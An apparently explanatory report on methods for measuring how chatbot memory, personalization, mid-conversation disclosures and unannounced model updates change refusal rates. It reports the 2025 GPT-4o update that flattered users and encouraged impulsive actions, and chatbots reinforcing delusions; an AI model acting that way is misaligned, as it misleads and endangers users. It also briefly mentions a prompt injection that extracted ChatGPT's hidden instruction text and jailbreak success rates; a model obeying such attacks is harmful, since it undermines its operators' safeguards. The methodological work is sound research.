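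Age is probably the most important example for refusals. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) introduced a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. If it estimates that one does, ChatGPT applies extra safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*, the signals include how long the account has existed, when it is usually active and how it is used. Turning off memory is unlikely to remove any of these signals.

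ChatGPT's estimate of a user's age can also change during a study. A new test account has no history, and sending hundreds of requests overnight is unusual. If either led ChatGPT to classify the account as a teenager's, refusals might rise in every condition. OpenAI emails adults whose accounts move to the teen version, so a tester can at least watch for that email.

The safety summaries described earlier, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, can also let one chat affect the next. A test that includes requests on these topics could trigger a summary and make ChatGPT more cautious in later chats, whether memory is on or off. Testing these requests on separate accounts would keep the summaries from affecting the other results.

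Finally, the company adds its own text around a user's custom instructions. In 2023, soon after the feature appeared, a user got ChatGPT to reveal this text. Willison reported in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* that it described the user's profile as "not relevant to 99% of requests" and told the model to consider whether the profile was related to the question. OpenAI may have changed this wording since. A tester who pastes the same custom instructions into an API call leaves out whatever text the company adds, which could make the model rely on the instructions more than it would in the app.

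### The field study

Wang and colleagues used real accounts instead of imitating the app. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, drawn equally from Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in, opened a new chat for each of the 13 questions and pasted the replies into a survey. The ChatGPT users also checked that memory was on.

Nine questions each asked for five recommendations, such as films or restaurants. The other four came from tests of knowledge and everyday morality, and the researchers chose ones on which the models' answers already varied. Replies from real accounts varied more than API replies on all nine recommendation questions. On the question of which companies the user might like, Patagonia appeared in 91% of API replies and 37% of account replies, a gap almost as large as the Tesla gap described earlier.

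The study measured no refusals, and it had no condition in which the same people used the app signed out or with personalization off. Let *on* be the result in the app with personalization, *off* the result in the app without it, and *API* the result from a plain API call. Then

$$\text{on}-\text{API}=(\text{on}-\text{off})+(\text{off}-\text{API})$$

The first bracket is the effect of personalization, and the second is the effect of everything else in the app. Wang and colleagues measured only the left side, so the gaps for Tesla and Patagonia combine both effects.

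A hypothetical chatbot refuses 30 of 100 requests through the API and 36 when they are sent from a signed-in account. If it refuses 32 from the same account with personalization turned off, personalization accounts for four of the six extra refusals and the rest of the app accounts for two.

The survey also asked ChatGPT users how many saved memories they had. Comparing accounts with none to accounts with many would give a rough idea of memory's effect, but heavy users probably differ from light users in other ways too.

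A refusal study with this design would need at least two answers per person. Let *p<sub>u</sub>* be the probability that the chatbot refuses a given question from user *u*, and let *p̄* be the average over all users. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\text{average of }p_u(1-p_u)+\text{variance of }p_u$$

The first term on the right is sampling noise, and the second is real variation between users. Collecting one answer per user lets us estimate only the left side. If 30% of users get a refusal, the chatbot may refuse each user 30% of the time, or it may always refuse the same 30% of users. Asking each person to send the question twice, in two new chats, would distinguish these cases, because 42% of users would get one refusal and one answer in the first case and none would in the second.

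The study also showed how hard it is to control what participants do. Only 800 of the 1,606 people who started the survey finished it, and some of those who left didn't want to log in to a chatbot or create an account, so people who worry about privacy may be underrepresented. The researchers checked 50 links to participants' chats, of which 32 worked and led to the right question. Four of those chats contained earlier conversation, even though the instructions asked for a new chat each time. This may not matter much for recommendations, but an earlier refusal in the same chat could easily affect the next reply.

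### Simulated users

Recruiting hundreds of people is expensive, so Wang and colleagues also tested three kinds of simulated user through the API. For the first, they placed a random conversation from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, before the question. For the second, they used a WildChat conversation closely related to the question. For the third, they used a profile made of one random description and five random sentences about a person. A profile could describe a village mayor who is also retired and has eight grandchildren.

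The simulated profiles tended to produce more varied replies than real accounts did. One likely reason is that every simulated profile put six sentences about the user before the question, whereas a real account may have few memories, and ChatGPT doesn't always use them. In a refusal test, simulated profiles could exaggerate how often personal details affect refusals.

The researchers also gave ten simulated users 514 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, every simulated user's score was lower than every score from ordinary API runs. This is good evidence that the added text affected accuracy, since chance would rarely produce such a clear separation. But the test had no placebo, so the scores may have dropped because there was extra text, regardless of what it said about the user.

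The paper also found that on 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave the simulated users with histories at least one answer that it hadn't given in ten ordinary runs. Ten more ordinary runs would also have produced some new answers by chance, but the paper doesn't report how many, so the 23% has no baseline.

Wang and colleagues suggest using their data from real accounts to improve simulations. A simulation should reproduce the difference in refusal rate between having personalization on and off. One that refuses 36 of 100 requests matches the invented account's total, but a wrong system message could produce that total even if personalization had no effect in the simulation.

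### An on-off test on one account

A better test uses one account and changes only the settings. The tester sends every request in a new chat under each condition, in random order, as Hagar did to guard against model updates.

Memory and custom instructions should vary separately. Suppose the invented chatbot gives these numbers of refusals per 100 requests:

| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
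| **Custom instructions off** | 32 | 34 |
| **Custom instructions on** | 33 | 36 |

Memory adds two refusals without custom instructions and three with them, for an average of 2.5. Custom instructions add an average of 1.5. A tester who switched both off at once would see four fewer refusals but wouldn't know that memory accounted for more of them.

ChatGPT's temporary chats are well suited to testing memory and custom instructions. Before the first message, the user chooses a personalized or an unpersonalized chat, and neither kind adds anything to memory. A personalized chat uses both memory and custom instructions, or memory alone if the tester deletes the custom instructions. An unpersonalized chat uses neither. It also has no plugins, so the tester should disconnect any plugins before starting so that the personalized chats have none either.

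Custom instructions are harder to test without memory, because the tester has to turn memory off for the whole account. When a user turns off the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT has learned from them for deletion within 30 days, and turning the setting back on may not restore the same memory. The tester can therefore leave this condition until last and run it alongside new unpersonalized chats. Comparing the two isolates the effect of custom instructions, even if the model has changed since the earlier runs.

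The separation still might not be perfect. OpenAI lists custom instructions among the sources that memory can use, so a fact could remain in memory after the tester deletes it from the instructions. The tester can check by asking about the fact in a new chat. Wang and colleagues similarly had participants ask "What is my name?", though ChatGPT can also take a name from the account.

Claude's memory is easier to switch on and off. Users can pause it without deleting anything, or turn it off for a single chat. A tester can get all four conditions by running chats with memory on and off, each with personal preferences filled in and left blank, while keeping the search of past chats off throughout.

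Gemini has a "Try without personalization" button, which regenerates a reply without the user's information. Pressing it only after a refusal would cause the selection error described earlier, so the tester needs to send every request with and without personalization.

Below a reply, ChatGPT sometimes lists the memories or chats it used. It is safer to count every reply under the setting the tester chose, and to use these lists only to see how often memory was used, than to drop replies in the memory condition that list no sources. Memory is more likely to come up for personal requests, which may have a different refusal rate anyway, so dropping the other replies would make the two conditions hard to compare. The lists can also be incomplete.

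### Keeping the test out of the memory

A test can change the memory whose effect it is supposed to measure. If a tester asks 50 questions about drug doses, the chatbot may save a note partway through that the user is interested in drug doses, and then treat the remaining questions differently. This can happen only in the condition with memory, so the note's effect would look like an effect of the user's real history.

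Chatbots save many memories without being asked. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had exported and donated. The histories contained 7,051 records of saved memories from 766 users. They searched the message before each save for commands such as "remember this" in four languages, allowing for misspellings. They found one in only 4.64% of cases and classified the other 95.36% as automatic. The search could have missed commands with unusual wording or in an earlier message, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

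Each record belongs to a single conversation, so ChatGPT saved something in roughly 4% of the 179,057 conversations. The rate was probably higher in conversations with memory on, because some people may have turned it off and some conversations may be older than the feature. A bare test question reveals less about the user than an ordinary chat does, but a test with hundreds of chats could still add several memories.

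Some of the saved facts might affect refusals. The researchers classified 135 records, or about 2%, as mainly about stigmatized conditions such as mental illness or substance use. Their figures for health information in general are less clear, because they report it in 41% of the records but gave 82% a score that means no personal health data.

The obvious precaution is to copy the list of memories before and after the test. This works for Claude, which shows users everything it remembers, but it has become less reliable for ChatGPT. Zaman and Hoque studied ChatGPT's older system, which saved separate entries. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that began to replace it in June 2026, which builds memory in the background from many conversations and revises it over time. Users see a summary of the highlights, so something from the test could enter memory without appearing in the summary.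 Notices that a memory has been saved aren't a reliable check either, since Zaman and Hoque sometimes saw none when ChatGPT saved a memory in their own trials of the older system.

ChatGPT's temporary chats largely avoid the problem of test chats altering memory because they can use memory without adding to it. In Claude, the settings that stop a chat from adding to memory also stop it from using memory, and Gemini's temporary chats have the same limitation. Turning off Personal Intelligence for a regular Gemini chat doesn't help, because Google may still use that chat to personalize later ones.

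Testers of those two products can delete new memories and test chats as they go. They need to delete both, because deleting a conversation in Claude doesn't delete the memories that came from it. They can also compare the first and second halves of the run. If the effect of memory is larger in the second half, the test itself may be the cause.

### What researcher access would add

Wang and colleagues ask AI companies to give researchers anonymized or realistic synthetic user profiles and to explain how personalization works. Profiles that match the real user population would help researchers choose test users. An outside tester can compare settings on 20 accounts but cannot know how common those kinds of user are.

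Access to the full input behind each reply would help even more, because it would show which memories the app retrieved, what instructions the company added and whether a safety summary was present. Researchers could repeat the same comparison months later if they had frozen copies of an account's memory and a fixed model version. A record of whether the model or a separate filter refused would show which part of the product responded to the user's information.

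The companies can run tests that outsiders can't. OpenAI measured the effect of its safety updates, including the summaries, on difficult test cases that spanned several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, and a safe response isn't always a refusal, so these figures don't show how much the refusal rate changed.

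OpenAI found that users in ordinary conversations had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. That makes a large increase in over-refusal unlikely, but a preference test could easily miss a few extra refusals per thousand chats. Counting refusals of harmless requests with and without the summaries would measure any increase directly, but only OpenAI can switch the summaries off.

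## Comparing refusals within one conversation

In most of the experiments so far, the model received the user's information before the conversation began. People also reveal things partway through a conversation. Someone might ask about sleeping pills, mention that they have depression, and then ask about the pills again. A tester can study the effect of the disclosure by sending the same request before and after it in one conversation, or by sending the request in separate conversations with and without it.

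Yildirim used a separate conversation for each bio, so an answer under one bio couldn't affect an answer under another. But this design doesn't show what happens when a user discloses something after ten minutes of chatting.

### What a before-and-after test gains

Two requests made in the same conversation usually reach the same model version within minutes of each other, and they share the same earlier messages. Separate conversations that develop independently don't share this history. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with psychiatric vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and a judge scored how concerning each chatbot's behavior was. They ran each pairing of user and chatbot three times, and differences between these repeats accounted for about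 a quarter of the variation in scores.

The drawback of this comparison is that the two requests differ in more than the disclosure. When the user asks again, the model's first answer is in its input, the conversation is longer, and the repetition itself may affect the reply.

### How an earlier answer affects the next one

Carryover is the effect that an earlier part of a test has on a later measurement. For example, a model tends to stick to its previous answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 12B 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, then let it change its answers, sometimes after advice supposedly from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when "xx" replaced it. When the answer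 was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed it.

A simple model shows what this would do to a refusal test. Suppose the chatbot repeats its earlier decision with probability *s* and otherwise decides afresh. If the refusal probability for a fresh decision is *p* before the disclosure and *q* after it, a before-and-after test measures

$$[sp+(1-s)q]-p=(1-s)(q-p)$$

Gemma changed visible answers about 40% as often as hidden ones, which corresponds to an *s* of about 0.6. At that value, a disclosure that raised refusals by 10 points would appear to raise them by only 4. Refusals may be less sticky than answers about latitudes, but any stickiness makes the disclosure's effect look smaller.

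Carryover can also make a later refusal less likely. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave opposing advice more weight than an ideal statistical reasoner would. A model may treat a repeated request as an objection to its earlier refusal and might then give in, regardless of what the user has disclosed.

Jordan's August 2026 experiment gives the most direct evidence on refusals. Before some of the test requests, the models received an extreme request, which they usually refused at least in part. It was either a larger version of the test request or a request on an unrelated topic. These are the shares of test requests that both judges labeled as answered:

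| Model | No earlier request | After an unrelated refusal | After refusing a larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | 16.3% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | 0.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 59.2% | 35.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 33.0% | 49.7% |
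| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |

An unrelated refusal earlier in the conversation made Opus 5 answer more often but made Haiku 4.5 almost never answer, though both are Anthropic models. A tester therefore can't correct for carryover by subtracting the same amount for every model. The content of the first reply also mattered. Opus 5 answered 42.3% of the test requests after completely refusing the larger version, but at least 97% when it hadn't completely refused. Some of this gap probably reflects easier questions, since a model that partly answers the larger version is also more likely to answer the smaller one. The experiment never repeated an identical request, so the carryover from a plain repeat is unknown.

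The same caution applies to observational data. Jordan cites a study of multi-turn attacks in which the success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the first reply was a refusal. The first refusal may have made later refusals more likely, but conversations that began with one may also have involved more obviously harmful requests.

An earlier answer can affect a later one even when the questions differ. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted either "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked another question about chess. Changing only that word shifted the next answer in all 22 open models tested. The direction of the shift can depend on the system message. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an earlier "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for 12% of question pairs when the system message described an opinion survey, and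 for 81% when it described a helpful assistant.

### Longer conversations and the missing washout

Any added message may also have an effect of its own. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) found that one neutral user message raised measured bias in seven of the eight models tested and lowered it in the other, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jordan found that compliance dropped after one harmless exchange, but not on requests from public benchmarks. Behavior can also drift over many turns. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots' replies became more concerning as conversations went on, but their simulated users were instructed to provoke failures, so length may not have been the cause.

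Medical researchers face a similar problem in crossover trials, where each patient takes both treatments. They schedule a washout period between treatments so that the first drug can leave the body. A conversation has no equivalent because its earlier messages normally stay in the context window, the text that the model can use for its next reply. Adding unrelated messages may weaken the influence of the earlier ones but doesn't remove them.

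In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) measured how long the influence lasts. Their simulated users made increasingly emotional disclosures and then returned to everyday topics. Just after the disclosures, 38 measures of the models' behavior differed significantly from those in conversations that had stayed on everyday topics. Four turns later, 30 of these differences were still detectable, and the median effect was 58% of its original size. The real decline may be smaller, because the researchers followed only effects that were significant at first, and some of those were probably overestimated.

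In one conversation, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks, then spent several turns on schedules and portfolio requirements. When the user later needed to find a project document, the model still gave advice in case searching "starts another panic attack". These measures covered the style and content of replies rather than refusals, but testers have little reason to expect a few turns of small talk to reset the conversation.

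### Branching the transcript

A new conversation with no memory is a complete washout, and a tester can start one without losing the shared history. Through an API, the model gets the whole transcript with every request, so the tester can copy a conversation exactly and continue each copy differently. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write or record a conversation up to the point where the user will disclose the fact, without including the test request. Save every message, including the system message and the model's replies.
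2. Make two copies. Add the disclosure to one and filler of equal length to the other.
3. Add the same short reply to both copies, or let the model write its own.
4. Send the test request once in each copy and record whether the model refuses.
5. Discard both copies and return to the saved transcript. Repeat many times, then use other transcripts, requests and wordings.

The earlier messages are identical in both branches, so they can't explain a difference in refusals. Neither branch contains an earlier answer to the test request, so the model has no decision to repeat and no objection to respond to. The branches are also equally long. Any difference in refusals must therefore come from the difference between the disclosure and the filler, from chance, or from both.

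The reply in step 3 affects what the test measures. *BayesBench* (2026), which tracks how models' judgments change as they learn more facts, uses the fixed reply "Noted." in one of its formats. A fixed reply keeps the two branches closely matched. If the model writes its own reply, a sympathetic answer to the disclosure may affect its next decision, as it could with a real user.

Weilnhammer and colleagues branched conversations to find out what led to worrying replies. In each conversation, they took the first reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern and replaced the user message before it with a calmer version. They then generated a new reply to each version of the message, which avoided the selection error of comparing new replies with ones picked for their high scores. The calmer message lowered the scores.

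They also replaced the chatbot's worrying reply with a safer one. The branches still differed five turns later, and the difference had not faded significantly. By then, though, the simulated user had received different replies in each branch and could have written different messages in response. Sending the test request straight after the disclosure or filler avoids this problem.

*Please Reach Out* (2026) made a similar comparison with mental health disclosures. Before a user described their symptoms, the model received either a text about a related disorder or a matched neutral text. The study measured how often the model recommended professional help, which the earlier text usually changed only slightly. It didn't measure refusals, but the paired texts could serve as disclosures and filler in a refusal test.

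A branching result applies to the history that the branches share. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' sycophancy test, the effect of a user's profile fell from 6.97 points to 1.82 when a long conversation from the same user was also present. Similarly, saying "I have depression" may change little if earlier messages already suggest it. A tester therefore needs several transcripts, just as they need several profile texts. Replies written by the tested model are the safest to use in these transcripts, since Armstrong cautions that inserted answers may influence a model differently from its own.

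### Splitting up a ten-point rise

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmless requests, each midway through its own conversation, and the chatbot refuses 30. The tester then mentions a diagnosis in every conversation and repeats the request, and the chatbot refuses 40. These counts are averages over many runs, to keep the arithmetic simple.

The before-and-after test shows a rise of 10 points. The tester then goes back to the transcripts as they stood after the first answer, adds filler instead of the diagnosis, and repeats the requests. This time the chatbot refuses 37 requests. Seven of the 10 points therefore appear without the diagnosis, so only three can be attributed to it.

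To find out where the seven points come from, the tester also runs both branches without asking the request beforehand:

| | After filler | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| **Request asked once** | 32 | 35 |
| **Request repeated** | 37 | 40 |

The longer conversation adds two refusals (from 30 to 32), repeating the request adds five (from 32 to 37), and the diagnosis adds three in either row. The branching design needs only the top row.

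The rows agree here because the effects are additive. If the chatbot tended to repeat its first decision, the diagnosis would make less difference in the bottom row, and subtracting the filler result wouldn't correct for this. So it is better to make the request only once in each branch.

*BayesBench* avoids carryover in another way. It asks its question at each turn but leaves the question and answer out of the history used for later turns. In the example, this method would give 30 refusals before the diagnosis and 35 after it. The five-point rise no longer includes the effect of repetition, but it still includes the two points from the longer conversation. The method is useful for finding where in a conversation refusals become more common. Yamaguchi and colleagues applied a similar method to a model's reasoning, generating ten new continuations after each sentence to find where the decision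 formed.

### Counterbalancing

Counterbalancing means varying the order of conditions so that the same one doesn't always come first. In a crossover trial, half the patients take the drug before the placebo and the other half take it afterward. A tester can't counterbalance a disclosure, such as a diagnosis, within one conversation, because the requests made without it always have to come first.

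The order of the requests can vary, however. Suppose a tester wants to compare the refusal rates of requests A and B, and half the conversations ask A first. Let *a* and *b* be their refusal rates when asked first, *c<sub>A</sub>* the change in A's rate when B comes before it, and *c<sub>B</sub>* the change in B's rate when A comes before it. Averaged over both orders, the measured difference is

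$$\left(a+\frac{c_A}{2}\right)-\left(b+\frac{c_B}{2}\right)=(a-b)+\frac{c_A-c_B}{2}$$

Carryover between requests A and B cancels only if it is equal in both directions. Armstrong asked every pair of questions in both orders and found that the direction of the effect depended mainly on the second question. A can therefore affect B differently than B affects A. Sending each request in its own branch removes carryover in both directions.

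Counterbalancing is more useful for the text before the request. Jordan used each extreme request equally often as a related and as an unrelated opener, so both conditions had the same openers. Jordan also rotated the unrelated openers through five pairings with the test requests. For Opus 5, the increase in compliance after an unrelated refusal ranged from 14.2 to 20.0 points across the pairings, so no single pairing produced the result. A tester can rotate several disclosures and fillers across the saved transcripts in the same way.

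## Before-and-after comparisons and unannounced model updates

Memories build up over weeks or months, so an obvious way to study them is to measure one user's refusals, wait, and measure again. Suppose a chatbot refuses 40% of a set of harmless requests from a new account in May and 30% in June, after a month of daily use. The chatbot may have become less cautious as it collected information about the user, or the company may have changed the model, its system message or a safety filter, which could have lowered refusals for everybody. Running each request many times in both months would reduce the noise but wouldn't separate the two causes.

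*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyzed four weeks of repeated conversations with GPT-4.1 and found that the model asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the weeks passed. The decline remained when the researchers held the mix of users' emotional states at its first-week values. This check rules out a shift in how often users were distressed as the explanation, but not a change in the model during those weeks.

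### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Updates can change refusals dramatically. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were then the models behind ChatGPT. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models weren't supposed to answer, sent them with and without a jailbreak, and labeled the replies to the plain questions by hand. These are the shares that got a direct answer:

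| Model and prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

The drop for GPT-4 is too large to be due to chance. Even if the five plain questions it answered in June were all ones it had refused in March, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.0025. The rise for GPT-3.5 is less certain, with a p-value between 0.03 and 0.11 depending on how many questions it answered both times.

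The largest change was on 1,506 questions from opinion polls, where GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. A tester who compared one user's refusals on these questions in March and June could have found a 75-point change without any personalization. GPT-3.5 kept answering nearly all of them, but 27% of its opinions changed. Random variation explains little of that shift, because when Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

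Critics of the study objected mainly to its tests of ability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a change in behavior isn't necessarily a loss of capability, and the paper's data support them. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, but the June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite. Since half the numbers were composite, it scored about 50% whatever its mathematical ability. The share of its programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, but once the researchers removed the extra text around the code, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%. The objection applies less to the results on sensitive questions, because refusing is itself a behavior.

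### Updates without a new name

The March and June versions had separate names, so testers could tell them apart. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that kept the old name. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly. It was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

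Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and the old model again. OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised further changes to training and system prompts, so ChatGPT might not stay the same after the old version was restored. OpenAI's statements aren't evidence about refusal rates, but a tester who measured on April 23 and again on April 26 would have compared two different models.

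Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that the behavior of the model served under one API name, gpt-5-chat-latest, reversed between mid-August and early October 2025. A language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. In August, negative behavior such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions was about ten times as intense as positive behavior such as pushing back or recommending help. In October, the ratio was roughly the opposite. The August results came from an earlier benchmark, so the testing itself might have changed, but GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which makes a change in GPT-5 the likelier explanation.

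Providers sometimes switch which model answers without changing the model name. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI uses a router that moves particularly sensitive conversations to reasoning models. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected the change from the model's answers in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Together AI also listed the redirect in its public changelog, but a tester who didn't read the changelog could easily have missed it.

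### Pinned versions

The simplest precaution is to pin the model, which means requesting a version name that the company promises not to reassign. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer versioned names, but only five document names that a user can pin. Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, and none of those seven discloses the exact version behind it. Pinning is therefore least available in chatbots, where memory matters most.

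Even when the model is pinned, the system prompt, safety classifier and routing can change while the model name stays the same. Microsoft's Azure, for example, by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same model may produce different refusal rates on the two services. Abraham and Bucknall found no company that lets an outsider verify that the system answering a request is the one described in its safety evaluations.

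### Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

A tester who has no reliable version name can send a fixed set of probe prompts at intervals and check whether the answers have changed. Because answers vary by chance, this requires a statistical test. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents one that needs only the text of the answers.

In their main experiments, they used 25 prompts asking a model to continue a snippet from Wikipedia, with about ten answers per prompt from each of the two systems under comparison. They cut each answer off at 50 tokens. The similarity *s* of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions where they have the same token. If *A* is the set of answers from May and *B* the set from June, the distance between them is

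$$D=\bar{s}_{AA}+\bar{s}_{BB}-2\,\bar{s}_{AB}$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each month, and the last is the average similarity between months. If nothing has changed, all three averages should be about equal and *D* close to zero. If answers share 12 tokens on average within each month but only 10 across months, *D* is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4.

To find out whether a *D* of 4 is larger than chance would produce, the tester pools the answers, splits them randomly into two new sets, and recalculates *D*, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a *D* of at least 4.

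With a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting watermarked output or quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

The test is less reliable in some settings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test had less than a 20% chance of detecting quantization in smaller models. Differences in serving software could also make two copies of the same model look different.

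Later methods need fewer or shorter answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires only one API answer per prompt, but the tester must have a full local copy of the model the API is supposed to serve, which rules out closed models such as ChatGPT's. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the probabilities that some APIs report for the first token of an answer. They sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none among the 19 OpenAI services.

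The 2026 method that detected Together AI's redirect works without those probabilities. It looks for prompts on which two opening tokens are almost tied at temperature 0, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days found eight lasting changes.

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) check a service every few hours with 800 very short requests and accumulate the evidence over time. In trials on their own server, they detected a switch to another model or to different serving software at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

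An alarm from any of these tests means that the output changed, but not necessarily that refusals did. The tests can also miss a change in refusals. For example, a new filter that blocks only questions about drugs would not change continuations of Wikipedia articles, so the probes should include requests like those in the refusal test.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measures behavior directly, using probes that include 35 harmful requests. To calibrate the test, Kaplan first compares a model with itself, which should give a difference of zero, and then retrains it on known proportions of harmful medical advice to see how large a shift the test can detect. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B behaved no differently after training on 75% harmful advice than after training on correct advice alone, but with reasoning off, its behavior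 shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A tester comparing two months therefore has to keep the reasoning setting the same.

### Difference-in-differences

Detecting an update doesn't remove its effect from the results, but a comparison group can. Suppose the tester had also sent the requests in anonymous chats in both months:

| | May | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized account | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
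| Anonymous chats | 40% | 33% | −7 points |

The anonymous chats used no memories, so the seven-point drop must have another cause, such as an update. Subtracting it from the drop for the personalized account leaves three points:

$$(30-40)-(33-40)=-3$$

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It attributes the three points to the month of memories by assuming parallel trends, which means that the account's refusal rate would have changed by the same number of points as the anonymous rate if the account had gained no memories.

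The assumption fails if the update changes how the chatbot uses memory. Suppose the account already had a few memories in May, which the chatbot mostly ignored, and the update made it rely on them more. Without any new memories, the account's refusal rate might then have fallen to 31%. The new memories would account for only one of the three points, and the update's effect on old memories would account for the other two. This is realistic, since the April 2025 update to GPT-4o included changes meant to make better use of memory.

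The June results alone still show that the chatbot refuses three percentage points less often with the account's information than without it. To find out how much of this comes from new memories, the tester needs to run the May memories on the June chatbot. Researchers with their own memory system can save a copy, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. With a consumer chatbot, the tester could approximate this using a second account that had the same memories in May and gained none afterward. In the example, the chatbot would refuse 31% of prompts from that account in June.

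Unequal starting rates can also break the assumption. If an update eliminates a quarter of all refusals, an account's refusal rate would fall 15 points from 60%, while the rate in anonymous chats would fall 10 points from 40%. The five-point difference would be counted as an effect of memory even if memory had no effect. The invented account avoids this problem because both rates start at 40%. Measuring both rates several times before the memories build up would help show whether they normally move together.

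The update also has to reach both groups at the same time. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users before release, so two accounts can have different models on the same day. An API is a poor comparison group for an app because a change to the app's system prompt may never reach the API. Sending the anonymous requests from the same account, with personalization turned off, reduces both risks.

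Finally, chance affects all four refusal rates. If they are equally noisy and independent, the standard error of the result is about 1.4 times that of the difference between any two of them.

### A five-day study with a control group

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues is a good precedent for this design, although it measured users' perceptions and behavior instead of refusals. The researchers randomly assigned the 992 participants to a chatbot with no personal information, one with summaries of their earlier sessions, or one with a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in. All three groups talked to their chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Because the groups ran at the same time, events that affected everyone were unlikely to be mistaken for effects of memory.

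Participants' ratings of how close they felt to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session in the control group. Ratings in the memory group rose by 0.03 points more per session, which was not a significant difference. Researchers studying only the memory group would have found a rise of about 0.18 points per session and might have attributed it to memory, although most of it came with repeated use. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness followed the same pattern.

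On the first day, before there were any memories to use, participants in the memory group were already less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group, by 0.34 points. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions may be responsible, since the memory group's chatbot had been told from the start how to personalize its answers. Someone who compared the groups only on the last day could have mistaken this difference for an effect of memory. A refusal study could avoid the problem by giving the control chatbot the same instructions with an empty memory.

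Memory seemed to affect what people told the chatbot. Personal disclosures rose faster in the memory group, by an extra 0.096 per session (p = 0.011), though this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests. Such a difference would complicate a study that counted refusals in participants' own conversations, because people who disclose more may also make different requests. Researchers could avoid this problem by sending fixed requests to the chatbot with a saved copy of each participant's memory.

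## Errors in classifying refusals

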